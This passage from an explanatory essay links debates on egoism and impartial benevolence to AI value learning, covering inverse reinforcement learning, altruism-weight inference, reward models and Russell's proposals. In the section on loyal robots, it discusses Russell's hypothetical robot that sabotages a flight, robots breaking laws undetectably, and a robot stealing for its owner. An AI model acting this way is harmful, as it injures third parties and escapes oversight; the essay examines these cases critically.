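The philosopher Roger Crisp took part in the debate in 2012, when he held something like Sidgwick's dualism. Crisp (2025) returns to it in a paper with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's. He begins by defending egoism against the evolutionary argument. Natural selection should favour people who care somewhat more about themselves and their relatives than about others, which is neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. Even if self-concern was useful to our ancestors, arithmetic was too, and its usefulness gives us no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

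De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite thinkers from Judaism, Confucianism and other traditions who seem to agree about benevolence. Crisp replies that those traditions usually tie duties to particular roles or to returning favours. Many also hold that some self-love is reasonable, so an egoist could cite them too.

Crisp nevertheless now doubts that self-interest is rational. He compares two choices. In the first, both options involve the same injustice and differ only in that one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier option. In the second, the options differ only in whether he does better and an innocent person does worse, or the reverse. He is less confident that he has a reason to favour himself. He also imagines visiting one planet where people waste happiness for no reason and another where people give up their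 own good for others. The people on the first planet seem less rational to him.

The choice about happiness applies directly to Maya. If the man would be happier with help and she would lose nothing by giving it, Crisp's principle gives her a reason to carry the suitcase. An egoist would have to say that she has no reason either way, which is hard to believe. The example of the unselfish planet is weaker evidence. It may show that people can rationally ignore their own interests, but egoism's opponents also need to show that it is irrational to ignore everyone else's.

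Crisp's other doubt concerns what a person is. An egoist thinks she should promote her own good throughout her life, which assumes that she remains the same person. Crisp, like Parfit, finds it more plausible that Tess will be the same person next Friday because her experiences are continuous and connected than because she has a soul. Crisp points out that an egoist can accept this and say that Tess should make that series of experiences go as well as possible. But he has come to take seriously a more radical, Buddhist view, that there are moments of consciousness but no lasting self that has them. If so, it is hard to see whose good an egoist should promote.

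This radical view would damage egoism, but it also undermines Sidgwick's question. If there are no selves, there is no Maya to have a reason. Crisp accepts that talk of events and their value might then replace talk of actions and reasons. We could still say it would be better if the suitcase reached the top of the stairs, but not that anyone has a reason to take it there.

### What objective reasons would cost

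Philosophers who believe in objective reasons have to say what a reason is. Parfit thought that being a reason is a basic feature of reality. He thought that saying a fact "counts in favour of" an act is only another way of saying that it gives a reason for the act. Smith finds this unsatisfying. He argues that we can explain reasons for belief in other terms, as evidence that the belief is true. If we can't explain reasons for desire and action in a similar way, "reason" covers two unrelated things, like the concept of "a-number-or-a-dog". Parfit's supporters can reply that a theory has to take something as basic. And the facts that give us reasons can be ordinary, like the fact that Friday will be painful, which gives Tess a reason.

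People who believe in such reasons also have to explain how we know about them. We do not see or hear these reasons, and if they have no effects on the world, no experiment could detect them. Parfit and Singer compare them to truths of mathematics, which we seem to grasp by thinking. But mathematicians usually agree about elementary arithmetic, whereas Sidgwick found two conflicting principles equally compelling.

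Disagreement among philosophers is a separate problem. Parfit hoped to reduce it by showing that the three moral theories converge, but he first had to revise Kant's theory and social contract theory. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admire him and share his belief in objective reasons, but they reject his combined theory in favour of a simpler utilitarianism. They also think he was wrong to accept that people have special reasons to favour themselves and those close to them. Crisp thinks that when equally capable philosophers disagree, each should stop believing that their own view is correct, even if it still seems true to them.

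Objective theories of reasons also have trouble explaining reasons based on ordinary tastes. If Joel prefers coffee to tea, the natural explanation of his reason to order coffee is that he likes it better. Parfit and others answer that the reason comes from the pleasure he will get, but Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, argues that they have not yet given a plausible alternative to the desire-based explanation.

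Despite these problems, a theory on which some reasons do not depend on preferences can say that suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it. No desire-based theory has supported that conclusion without controversial assumptions about rationality. If it is true, the ideally coherent Caligula is overlooking a reason to stop, and people too weak to bargain have a claim on those who could safely ignore them. An altruist can also side with a prisoner against 1,001 sadists without merely imposing her own tastes. Chappell compares desire-based theories to an irrigation system with no water in it. He thinks they have a less obvious problem of their own, because it is puzzling that we should have reason to pursue things we have no reason to want.

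Maya would have a reason to carry the suitcase even if she never came to care about the man. Philosophers disagree about how much that reason should count against her own convenience. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would weigh his good and hers equally. Parfit would let her give more weight to her own, but she has a free hand and nothing to lose, so she would have little reason to refuse.

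## Inferring concern for others from what people choose

Watching what Maya chooses might show us how much weight she gives to a stranger's needs, whether or not that is the weight she ought to give them. Some engineers want AI systems to learn people's values this way, because it is often hard to write down what a system should aim at. A chess program can get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has an equally simple rule for cleaning a table, let alone for being considerate.

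A reward function is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for an AI system to maximise. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour roughly maximises it. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that economists independently developed very similar methods. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. In principle, the same approach could show how people trade off their own interests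 against other people's.

### How the inference works

People do not always choose what they like best. Many of these methods therefore assume that people make random mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the noisy-choice model, the probability that a person chooses an option c rises with the exponential of its utility:

P(c) = exp(βU(c)) / (the sum of exp(βU(d)) over every available option d)

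Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call β the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to choose the best option. If a choice affects what she can do later, U(c) has to include the later rewards too. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

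so only the difference between the two utilities matters.

Developers of chatbots use this two-option formula to build reward models. Raters look at two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and training adjusts these numbers to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In other words, it maximises the sum, over all the comparisons, of

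ln [1 / (1 + exp(−[r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply)]))]

If raters choose one reply over another four times out of five, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Separately, they have to decide how to combine the judgements of raters who disagree.

### One gift and four explanations

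Suppose Dina has 10 units of money and gives 3 to a stranger. We could assume that her utility is ln(kept) + a × ln(given), where ln(given) stands for the stranger's welfare and a is her altruism weight, the weight she puts on his welfare. The logarithms mean that each extra unit matters less to someone who already has more. If she gives x units, her utility is ln(10 − x) + a × ln(x), which is highest when 1/(10 − x) = a/x. She gave 3, so a = 3/7, or about 0.43.

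With the noisy-choice model, we can also use her mistakes. If a is 3/7, giving 1 has a utility of 2.20, giving 3 has 2.42 and giving 5 has 2.30. If β is 5, she would choose to give 3 rather than 1 about 75% of the time, and 3 rather than 5 about 64% of the time. An observer who knew only these two percentages could calculate both a and β, if the formula was right.

But the figure of 0.43 depends heavily on the formula. We might use square roots instead of logarithms, or suppose that Dina believes the stranger already has 5 units. She might also be purely selfish but dislike looking mean, in which case the second term in her utility represents her reputation and disappears when nobody is watching. All four explanations in the table fit her gift of 3 exactly.

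| Explanation | Altruism weight | Gift if an experimenter triples whatever she gives | Gift if nobody can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms | 0.43 | 3 | 3 |
| Square roots | 0.65 | 5.6 | 3 |
| Logarithms, and she thinks he already has 5 | 1.14 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Selfish, but dislikes looking mean | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the third row, Dina cares more about the stranger than about herself. She keeps 7 units and believes he will end up with 8. In the last row, she does not care about him at all. Even if we knew she did care, we could not tell from the weight whether she gave out of sympathy or what Sen called commitment. To choose between the explanations, we need to see what she does when the circumstances change, and economists have run many such experiments.

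### What people give, and when they stop

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one participant some money and lets her decide how much to pass to another, who has no say. Christoph Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) combined the results of 616 versions of the game. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money, which corresponds to an altruism weight of 0.39 if utility is logarithmic in money. But most gave much more or much less than that. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

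James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether such choices fit any stable preference. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), they asked 176 people to divide tokens several times, and varied how much a token was worth to the giver and to the recipient. Someone with stable preferences who chooses division A when B is available should not also choose B when A is available and cheaper. About nine in ten participants never contradicted themselves in this way, and most of the others did so only slightly.

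Changing the value of a gift also helps separate different kinds of concern. Suppose each participant has 10 tokens and the experimenter triples whatever she gives. Someone who wants to maximise the total should give all 10, while someone who wants both people to get the same amount should give 2.5. Andreoni and Miller found that about 23% of people always kept everything, 14% always equalised the payoffs and 6% always maximised the total. The rest fell in between.

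These results show that people can be as consistent in giving as in shopping, but they do not show why people give, because someone who cares only about her reputation can be consistent too. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues looked for this motive by running a dictator game in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Well over half of the participants kept all the money. Some still gave, so reputation with others cannot be the whole explanation.

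In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List changed the options people had. Both players started with $5, and one of them got another $5 that she could share. When she could only give or keep money, 71% of people gave something. When she could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave something, and when she could take up to $5, 10% did.

An altruism weight like the one we worked out for Dina cannot explain this. Someone who prefers giving $1 to giving more or less should still like it best when taking becomes possible. One explanation is that people want to avoid the meanest option available, and keeping the money is the meanest option only when they cannot take any. Erna's choice about the apple depended on the other options in the same way. An AI system that learned from only the first version of the game would overestimate how generous people would be in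 the third.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang found that people may also avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), participants first chose between two options: $6 for themselves and $1 for someone else, or $5 for each. Of 19 people, 14 chose the equal split. If we value each option as the chooser's money plus a times the other person's money, preferring the equal split means that 5 + 5a > 6 + a, so a must be more than 0.25.

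Another 32 people chose between $6 and $5 for themselves without knowing which option was better for the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Anyone with a weight above 0.25 should have clicked, because she would want to give up $1 if the other person would gain $4. But 14 of the 32 did not click. Of the 16 people whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 6 chose the equal split.

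The groups were small, but the difference is hard to explain if people simply care how much the other person gets. Some participants may have wanted to avoid feeling mean, which they could do by staying ignorant. Studying choices made in private would not reveal this motive, since people can feel mean even when nobody else is watching. An AI system that learned from the first group's choices might warn its user that a purchase would harm someone, while one that learned from the second group's might say nothing.

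### Rewards that fit any behaviour

More experiments would rule out more explanations, but some ambiguities come from the method itself. Ng and Russell noticed that a reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour. If nothing matters to Dina, every choice is equally good for her, including giving 3 units.

They also worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given pattern of behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for someone who takes action 1 in every state:

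(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

Here R lists the reward in each state, P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under actions 1 and a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the person keeps taking action 1. The condition means that she could never do better by taking action a once and then going back to action 1. If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds.

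Ng and Russell suggested choosing among the many solutions by looking for a reward function that makes the observed behaviour much better than the alternatives while keeping the rewards small. This rule of thumb excludes the zero reward in most cases, but *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent who wanted nothing could behave in any way, including exactly like someone with definite goals.

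The noisy-choice model has its own trivial solution. Rawat and Rust show that we can set the reward for each choice equal to the logarithm of how often the person makes it. If Dina gives 3 units 75% of the time and 1 unit 25% of the time, rewards of ln(0.75) and ln(0.25) reproduce those percentages exactly but contain no further information.

Other solutions look more sensible but can be more misleading. Suppose a man takes a bus to a sick neighbour's street every day, delivers soup and goes home. He values a reward one step later at 0.9 times the same reward now. Both reward functions below imply that he should do this.

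| Action | He wants his neighbour to eat | He likes catching the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Catch the bus | 0 | 9 |
| Deliver the soup | 10 | 0 |
| Go home without delivering it | 0 | −10 |

We get the second column from the first by a general method. We choose any number h for each state. Then, to the reward for each action, we add 0.9 times the h of the state the action leads to and subtract the h of the state the man is leaving. Here h is 10 for the neighbour's street and 0 for home. The method changes the reward for each action but never changes which plan is best.

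Suppose roadworks force the bus to turn round before it reaches the neighbour's street. If the man has the first reward function, he has no reason to catch the bus. If he has the second, he gets a reward of 9 every time he catches it, so he should ride round all day. An AI system that inferred the second function would predict his old routine perfectly but be badly wrong about what he cared about.

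The roadworks also suggest a solution, because we can learn more by watching someone in different environments. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for certain simple kinds of reward, watching two agents who want the same things but differ in patience can also be enough. Both results assume we already know how people get from what they want to what they do.

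### Telling a person's goals from her errors

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and an observer does not know in advance which of their choices are mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains everything about how the person reasons, including her biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So if we make no assumptions about how Dina reasons, her gift is compatible with her wanting anything at all.

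Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The table applies their argument to Dina.

| What Dina wants | How she gets from what she wants to what she does |
|---|---|
| Money for herself, and some for the stranger | Fairly sensibly, with some human biases |
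| Nothing | She gives 3 whatever she wants |
| To give exactly 3 | She does what she most wants at that moment |
| Anything except to give 3 | She does what she least wants at that moment |
| The opposite of the first row | The opposite of the first row |

The second, third and fourth explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, because each adds only a line or two to a description of what Dina does. The first is probably much longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's reasoning would have to include facts like these.

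The last explanation takes the first and puts a minus sign in front of both parts. Dina wants herself and the stranger to be as poor as possible, but she always chooses what she wants least, so she behaves just like a kind person. Two minus signs add very little length, so this explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one. A system that relied on simplicity alone could not determine whether to help Dina or thwart her.

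Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated than the degenerate ones, and they support this mainly with examples. Their point about minus signs is better supported, though it assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. More data would not remove the ambiguity, because they already suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also show that whatever an AI system does for a person, its shortfall is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

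People do manage to understand each other. If a man drops a brick on his foot and screams, observers conclude that he dislikes the pain. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that AI systems will need some too, because observation alone could not supply them.

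*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a practical way to supply them, by collecting behaviour on tasks where we already know the rewards. We could tell Dina to earn as much as possible for the stranger in some complicated game, see what mistakes she made, and allow for similar mistakes when she was free to choose. This works only if she reasons the same way when following instructions as when pursuing her own goals. The hidden-payoff experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since people who are paid to find something out will presumably click the button.

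### Mistaken beliefs and biased choosers

Recently, researchers have mostly tried to replace the assumption of random error with something closer to how people behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns against simply adding a list of known biases to the model, because the list may leave out important ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the rationality parameter from one piece of feedback to the next, so that a system can give less weight to a rating that seems to reflect a bias without ignoring all other feedback from the same kind of situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, common in earlier work, that people behave the same way throughout. Someone who has just started giving to charity may still be finding out which charities are good, in which case her early choices are poor evidence of what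 she wants.

According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the inferred reward is still well defined if the assumed model of choice is wrong, but it may not be the person's true reward.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that some biases are impossible to detect by observation alone. Suppose a donor chooses between two charities every month and hears whether each donation did any good. One charity succeeds 80% of the time and the other 40%, but she mistakes half of all failures for successes. To her, the charities seem to succeed 90% and 70% of the time. She will therefore choose exactly as an unbiased donor would if those were the true rates. An observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess whether she is biased, however long he watches.

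The proof assumes that the donor learns by making a random guess, in line with her current beliefs, about how good each charity is, and then picking the one with the higher guess. But the problem seems likely to be more general. Tom, for example, might have kept his £50 only because he thought the relief fund had closed.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes learn more by intervening. For example, the observer could test for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. If a donor is confident that a charity works, the observer could arrange for a long run of her donations to fail. An unbiased donor would eventually give up on the charity, while one with a strong enough confirmation bias would carry on. The test can fail for a bias that does not depend on what the donor believes, like the one in the previous example. It also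 requires someone to make a person's choices fail, and when those choices are donations, this would harm other people too.

### Altruism weights and value systems

If researchers make assumptions about how people choose, they can estimate how much weight people give to others. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk did this in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019). Students in Zurich made many choices between two ways of dividing money, and the researchers sorted them using a version of the noisy-choice model and found three types. The first gave a large positive weight to the other person's money, and the second gave it a smaller positive weight. The third was selfish when ahead but gave the other person's money a large negative weight when behind, so these people would pay to make someone richer than themselves worse off.

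No purely selfish type emerged, and the types were stable over time. Separate estimates for each student predicted new choices only slightly better than the three types did. This is encouraging for inferring concern for others from limited data. But the estimates describe how students divided small sums in a laboratory, and List's results suggest that the same people might have looked less generous if given different options. The third type also shows that accurate inference will sometimes reveal antisocial preferences.

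Computer scientists have begun to infer the weights people or other agents give to several values at once. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) define an agent's value system by how much weight it gives each value. Their method has to learn, from behaviour and comparisons, both what each value amounts to in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it. They test it in two simulations, one about firefighters and the other about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. In the route simulation, the values tend to go together, which makes the weights hard to separate. If the fastest route is usually also the safest, we learn little from a driver's choice of it about whether she cares more about speed or safety.

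A second paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, sorts the members of a society into groups with similar weights. The weights in each value system add up to 1, so if the values were one's own welfare and other people's, Dina's weights would be 0.7 and 0.3. Grouping people helps because a single set of weights for a whole society may describe nobody in it. For example, if half the members kept everything and the other half split everything equally, the average gift would be 25%, an amount nobody gave.

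This method assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. That may be true of speed or cost, but people who care equally about others can disagree about what helping them involves. In Carlsmith's example, a grandmother and grandson disagree about whether a games console would be good for him. The researchers again test their method on simulated societies, whose agents can have fixed weights for a method to find. Dina may not have fixed weights if what she gives depends on who is watching and what else she could do.

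### From how much people care to how much they should

Suppose someone solved all these problems and used an AI system to establish with certainty that Dina's altruism weight was 3/7. A rational egoist would say that she has no reason to give the stranger's welfare any weight for its own sake. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that she ought to give it a weight of 1. Both sides could accept the finding, because they disagree about what she has reason to do.

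Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Their result concerns the difference between what a person does and what she wants. Even with assumptions about how she reasons, we cannot derive what would be right from what she wants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, since the people could be mistaken.

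Gabriel adds that designers who let a system learn its values from data still have to decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out plainly unethical people. If a system learned from the ideally coherent Caligula, it ought to conclude that he gives other people's welfare a large negative weight, but it could not learn from him whether to act on that weight.

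## Whose preferences an AI system should satisfy

Even if an AI system could learn exactly what Dina, Caligula and everyone else wants, its designers would still have to decide whose wishes it should carry out. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes that a machine's only purpose should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from people's behaviour. The machine would not adopt these preferences as its own. A robot in a vegetarian household would avoid cooking meat there, but if its owner lent it to the neighbours, it could cook meat for them.

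Slides by Russell on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019) show how a person could teach such a machine. Suppose Harriet values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49 cents, but her robot, Robbie, has no information about which she prefers. She makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Robbie watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Two staples are worth $1.02 to her, and one of each is worth only $1.00. But if she makes two staples, Robbie will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, bringing the total to $46.92. If she makes one of each, Robbie will infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, bringing the total to $51.00.

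If Robbie the robot is uncertain about Harriet's preferences, it also has a reason to let her switch it off, since she probably reaches for the switch only when it is about to do something she would dislike. But none of this determines what Robbie should do when Harriet's preferences conflict with someone else's.

### A robot that serves its owner

The simplest design is a robot that pays attention only to its owner's preferences. In Russell's example, Harriet has arranged to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary. Her robot, Robbie, solves the problem by causing a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane.

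If Harriet cared about the other passengers, Robbie would not do this. A loyal robot gives other people the same weight that its owner gives them. If Maya sent such a robot up the station stairs with one hand free, it would walk past the man with the suitcase, just as she would. If a loyal robot's owner were a sadist, it would look for ways to hurt people.

Russell thinks that making owners legally liable for what their robots do would only lead the robots to break the law undetectably. Robots could also do a lot of harm legally. Robbie might jump queues, or ignore a passer-by who is having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. People seldom exploit every loophole, because they understand the morality behind the law or aren't clever enough. A very capable loyal robot might lack that understanding and be clever enough to exploit them all.

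The economist Robin Hanson is less worried. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, his review of the book, he argues that if nearly everyone had an advanced robot, the robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. This is a reasonable reply for people who own robots, but like the bargains that Gauthier and Binmore described, it offers little to people who cannot retaliate.

### A robot that serves everyone

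Russell also considers a robot that gives everyone's preferences equal weight, as Harsanyi's theorem recommends for an impartial agent. When Harriet comes home hungry and asks the robot for dinner, it tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and it would help no one.

He suggests several remedies. Robbie could be somewhat more loyal to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Society could compensate her when Robbie helps other people. Robots could also coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once.

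Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet's preferences could lead Robbie to steal for her. Suppose dinner is worth 1 unit to Harriet, and Robbie's help is worth 50 units to a hungry stranger. Robbie will stay with Harriet only if her preferences count more than 50 times as much as the stranger's. If they count 60 times as much, Robbie will also take food worth 50 units to the stranger to give Harriet a benefit of 1 unit.

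A commenter on Hanson's review suggests treating harm differently from a failure to help. Robbie could then make Harriet's dinner but not steal the ingredients. This resembles Gauthier's rule against gaining at other people's expense. The suggestion seems sensible, but it adds a moral rule to the design, so Robbie would no longer simply add up preferences.

The philosopher John Tasioulas thinks that such rules matter more than the sum of satisfied preferences. In *To the shoemakers and the ship builders* (2025), he objects that Russell's approach could override important rights, and that people's preferences may be racist or sexist. Russell denies that a utilitarian would kill one person to give their organs to five others, because everyone would feel intolerably insecure under such a policy. But this reply works only if people find out about the policy, and Russell himself worries about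 robots that act without being detected.

Disagreement about the facts creates another difficulty. Suppose Alice wants to go to the cinema and is 90% sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is 90% sure it will be sunny. Both will be happy if Robbie, their robot, promises the cinema in the rain and the beach in the sun, because each expects to get the outing they want. Russell describes a result according to which a robot that makes the best plans, as judged by each person's own beliefs, must change how much weight it gives each person's preferences depending on how accurate their predictions prove. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, her preferences will then count nine times as much as his.

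### Kindness, spite and envy

Robbie also has to account for people's preferences about others. Russell represents these with altruism weights, which he calls "caring factors". Suppose Alice is selfish, Bob gives her welfare a weight of 0.5, and Robbie has 10 units of food to divide between them. Robbie maximises the sum of their utilities, so Alice's welfare counts 1.5 times, like the son's in the music school example. If each person's welfare is the logarithm of the food they get, Robbie gives Alice 6 units and Bob 4.

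| | Alice's food | Bob's food | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbie's choice | 6 | 4 | 1.79 | 2.28 | 4.07 |
| Equal split | 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 2.41 | 4.02 |

Bob gets less food because he is kinder. Russell acknowledges this but replies that Bob would be at peace with it and would resist taking anything from Alice, whereas in this example Bob would prefer the equal split. When Robbie has maximised the total, moving a little food from Alice to Bob must help Bob about as much as it hurts Alice. If Alice is selfish, losing food hurts her, so Bob will always want some more. Robbie's choice therefore penalises Bob for his kindness, and Bob has reason to object.

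If Alice's altruism weight is negative, she wants Bob to be worse off for its own sake. Russell agrees with Harsanyi that Robbie should ignore such wishes. He is more hesitant about envy and pride, which are much more common than sadism. An envious person minds the gap between someone else's welfare and his own. We can write Bob's utility, if he both cares about Alice and envies her, as

own welfare + a × (Alice's welfare) − e × (Alice's welfare − own welfare)

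where a measures how much he cares and e how much he envies her. This is the same as

(1 + e) × (own welfare) + (a − e) × (Alice's welfare)

If Bob's envy of Alice (e) is greater than his concern for her (a), he will pay to make her worse off, like the students in Zurich who did this to people richer than themselves. If e is smaller than a, Bob will seem less kind than he is. His choices reveal only the ratio (a − e)/(1 + e), which is 0.2 if he cares a little (a = 0.2) and feels no envy, but also if he cares a lot (a = 0.5) and is somewhat envious (e = 0.25).

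Russell considers giving envy and pride little or no weight, but warns that they may be hard to separate from a lack of concern and may be essential to self-esteem. The first problem is serious because, under the formula, Robbie would have to use a weight of 0.2 in one case and 0.5 in the other to ignore Bob's envy, even though Bob makes the same choices in both.

### Why preferences cannot choose the design

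Asking people whether they want a loyal robot or an impartial one doesn't settle which to build, because the result depends on how much each person's preferences count. Suppose Harriet prefers the loyal robot by 10 units, and two hungry strangers each prefer the impartial one by 8. If only Harriet's preferences count, the loyal robot wins. If everyone's count equally, the impartial robot wins by 16 to 10. If Harriet's count double because she is paying, the loyal robot wins by 20 to 16.

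Any answer depends on how much each person's preferences count, which is the question we were trying to settle. A vote would not help, because someone has to decide who can vote. Leaving it to the market would favour Harriet, since the strangers cannot afford robots. More accurate information about what people want would not help either, because the example already assumes that we know.

On a desire-based theory of reasons, the designer has most reason to build whichever robot best serves her own preferences, which may be to make money or to feed the hungry. If universal benevolence is true, she has an objective reason to give the strangers' needs as much weight as Harriet's. That reason might still favour a robot with some loyalty, if people would buy it and it would do more good than a robot nobody bought.

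### Many raters and one reward model

Chatbot developers already have to combine many people's preferences, and they often do so without explicitly choosing a rule, by fitting one reward model to all their raters' comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on users' ratings makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly harms the poorer ones.

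Suppose reply A leaves out the grants and reply B mentions them. Sixty per cent of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 5 units. If we count each person's less preferred reply as 0, the average utility of A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and that of B is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. But if raters always choose the reply they prefer, they choose A 60% of the time, and the reward model gives A the higher score.

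With only two replies to compare, the reward model follows majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, it ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any reply.

An irrelevant third reply can then change the winner. Suppose reply C mentions the grants but is badly written. The 60% rank the replies A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

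| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average | Average if A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 40% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 50% |

B now beats A overall, although no one has changed their mind about A and B. A's supporters can reverse this by pretending to prefer C to B, as the last column shows. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

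They also identify cases where the reward model does rank replies by average utility, such as when people's utilities differ from the average in a similar, random way for every reply. But they prove that no method can always recover this ranking from error-free comparisons alone.

They propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of one, so that developers can see where the data conflict. They tested it on comparisons that some raters had made by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. The new model did so 13% of the time when it judged replies by the low end of their range, and it was nearly as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful replies. Judging replies this way is attractive when the low scores reflect danger. In the grants example, it might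 also make the chatbot avoid any reply that a few people strongly disliked, so developers would still have to decide when a minority should have a veto.

### What mistakes reveal

Mistakes can make the result better. In the noisy-choice model, people who care a lot about a choice make fewer mistakes, so their mistakes contain information about how strong their preferences are. If the rationality parameter β is 1, A's supporters choose A about 73% of the time, and B's supporters choose B more than 99% of the time. The share of all choices that go to A is

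0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.44

B therefore wins, as it does on average utility. The table shows what happens with other values of β.

| β | Share of choices for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | B |
| 1 | 44% | B |
| 2 | 53% | A |
| No mistakes | 60% | A |

Once a preference is fairly strong, choices reveal little about how much stronger it is. If β is 1 and B's supporters preferred it by 500 units instead of 5, A's share would still be about 44%, because they already choose B almost every time. The model also assumes that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate when the same amount is at stake. If A's supporters were more careful but their preferences were no stronger, with a β of 2 while B's supporters kept a β of 1, A's share would be 53%. Fitting a reward model to these choices could not show whether raters were careful or had strong preferences.

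Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any permitted chatbot could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method's chatbot achieves. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that each person follows the noisy-choice model with the same β, and that developers collect an unlimited number of comparisons. If each rater makes only one comparison and there are very many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

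(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β, this is about β/2. To see where the loss comes from, let β be 5 and suppose that a fifth of raters give one special reply a utility of 1 and every other reply 0. The rest give the special reply 0 and every other reply 0.1. The special reply has an average utility of 0.2, and the others have 0.08. Yet raters choose the special reply over any other almost exactly half the time, and if the minority were slightly smaller, it would be exactly half. A developer choosing among a hundred replies would then have to guess, and would usually get 0.08 instead of 0.2.

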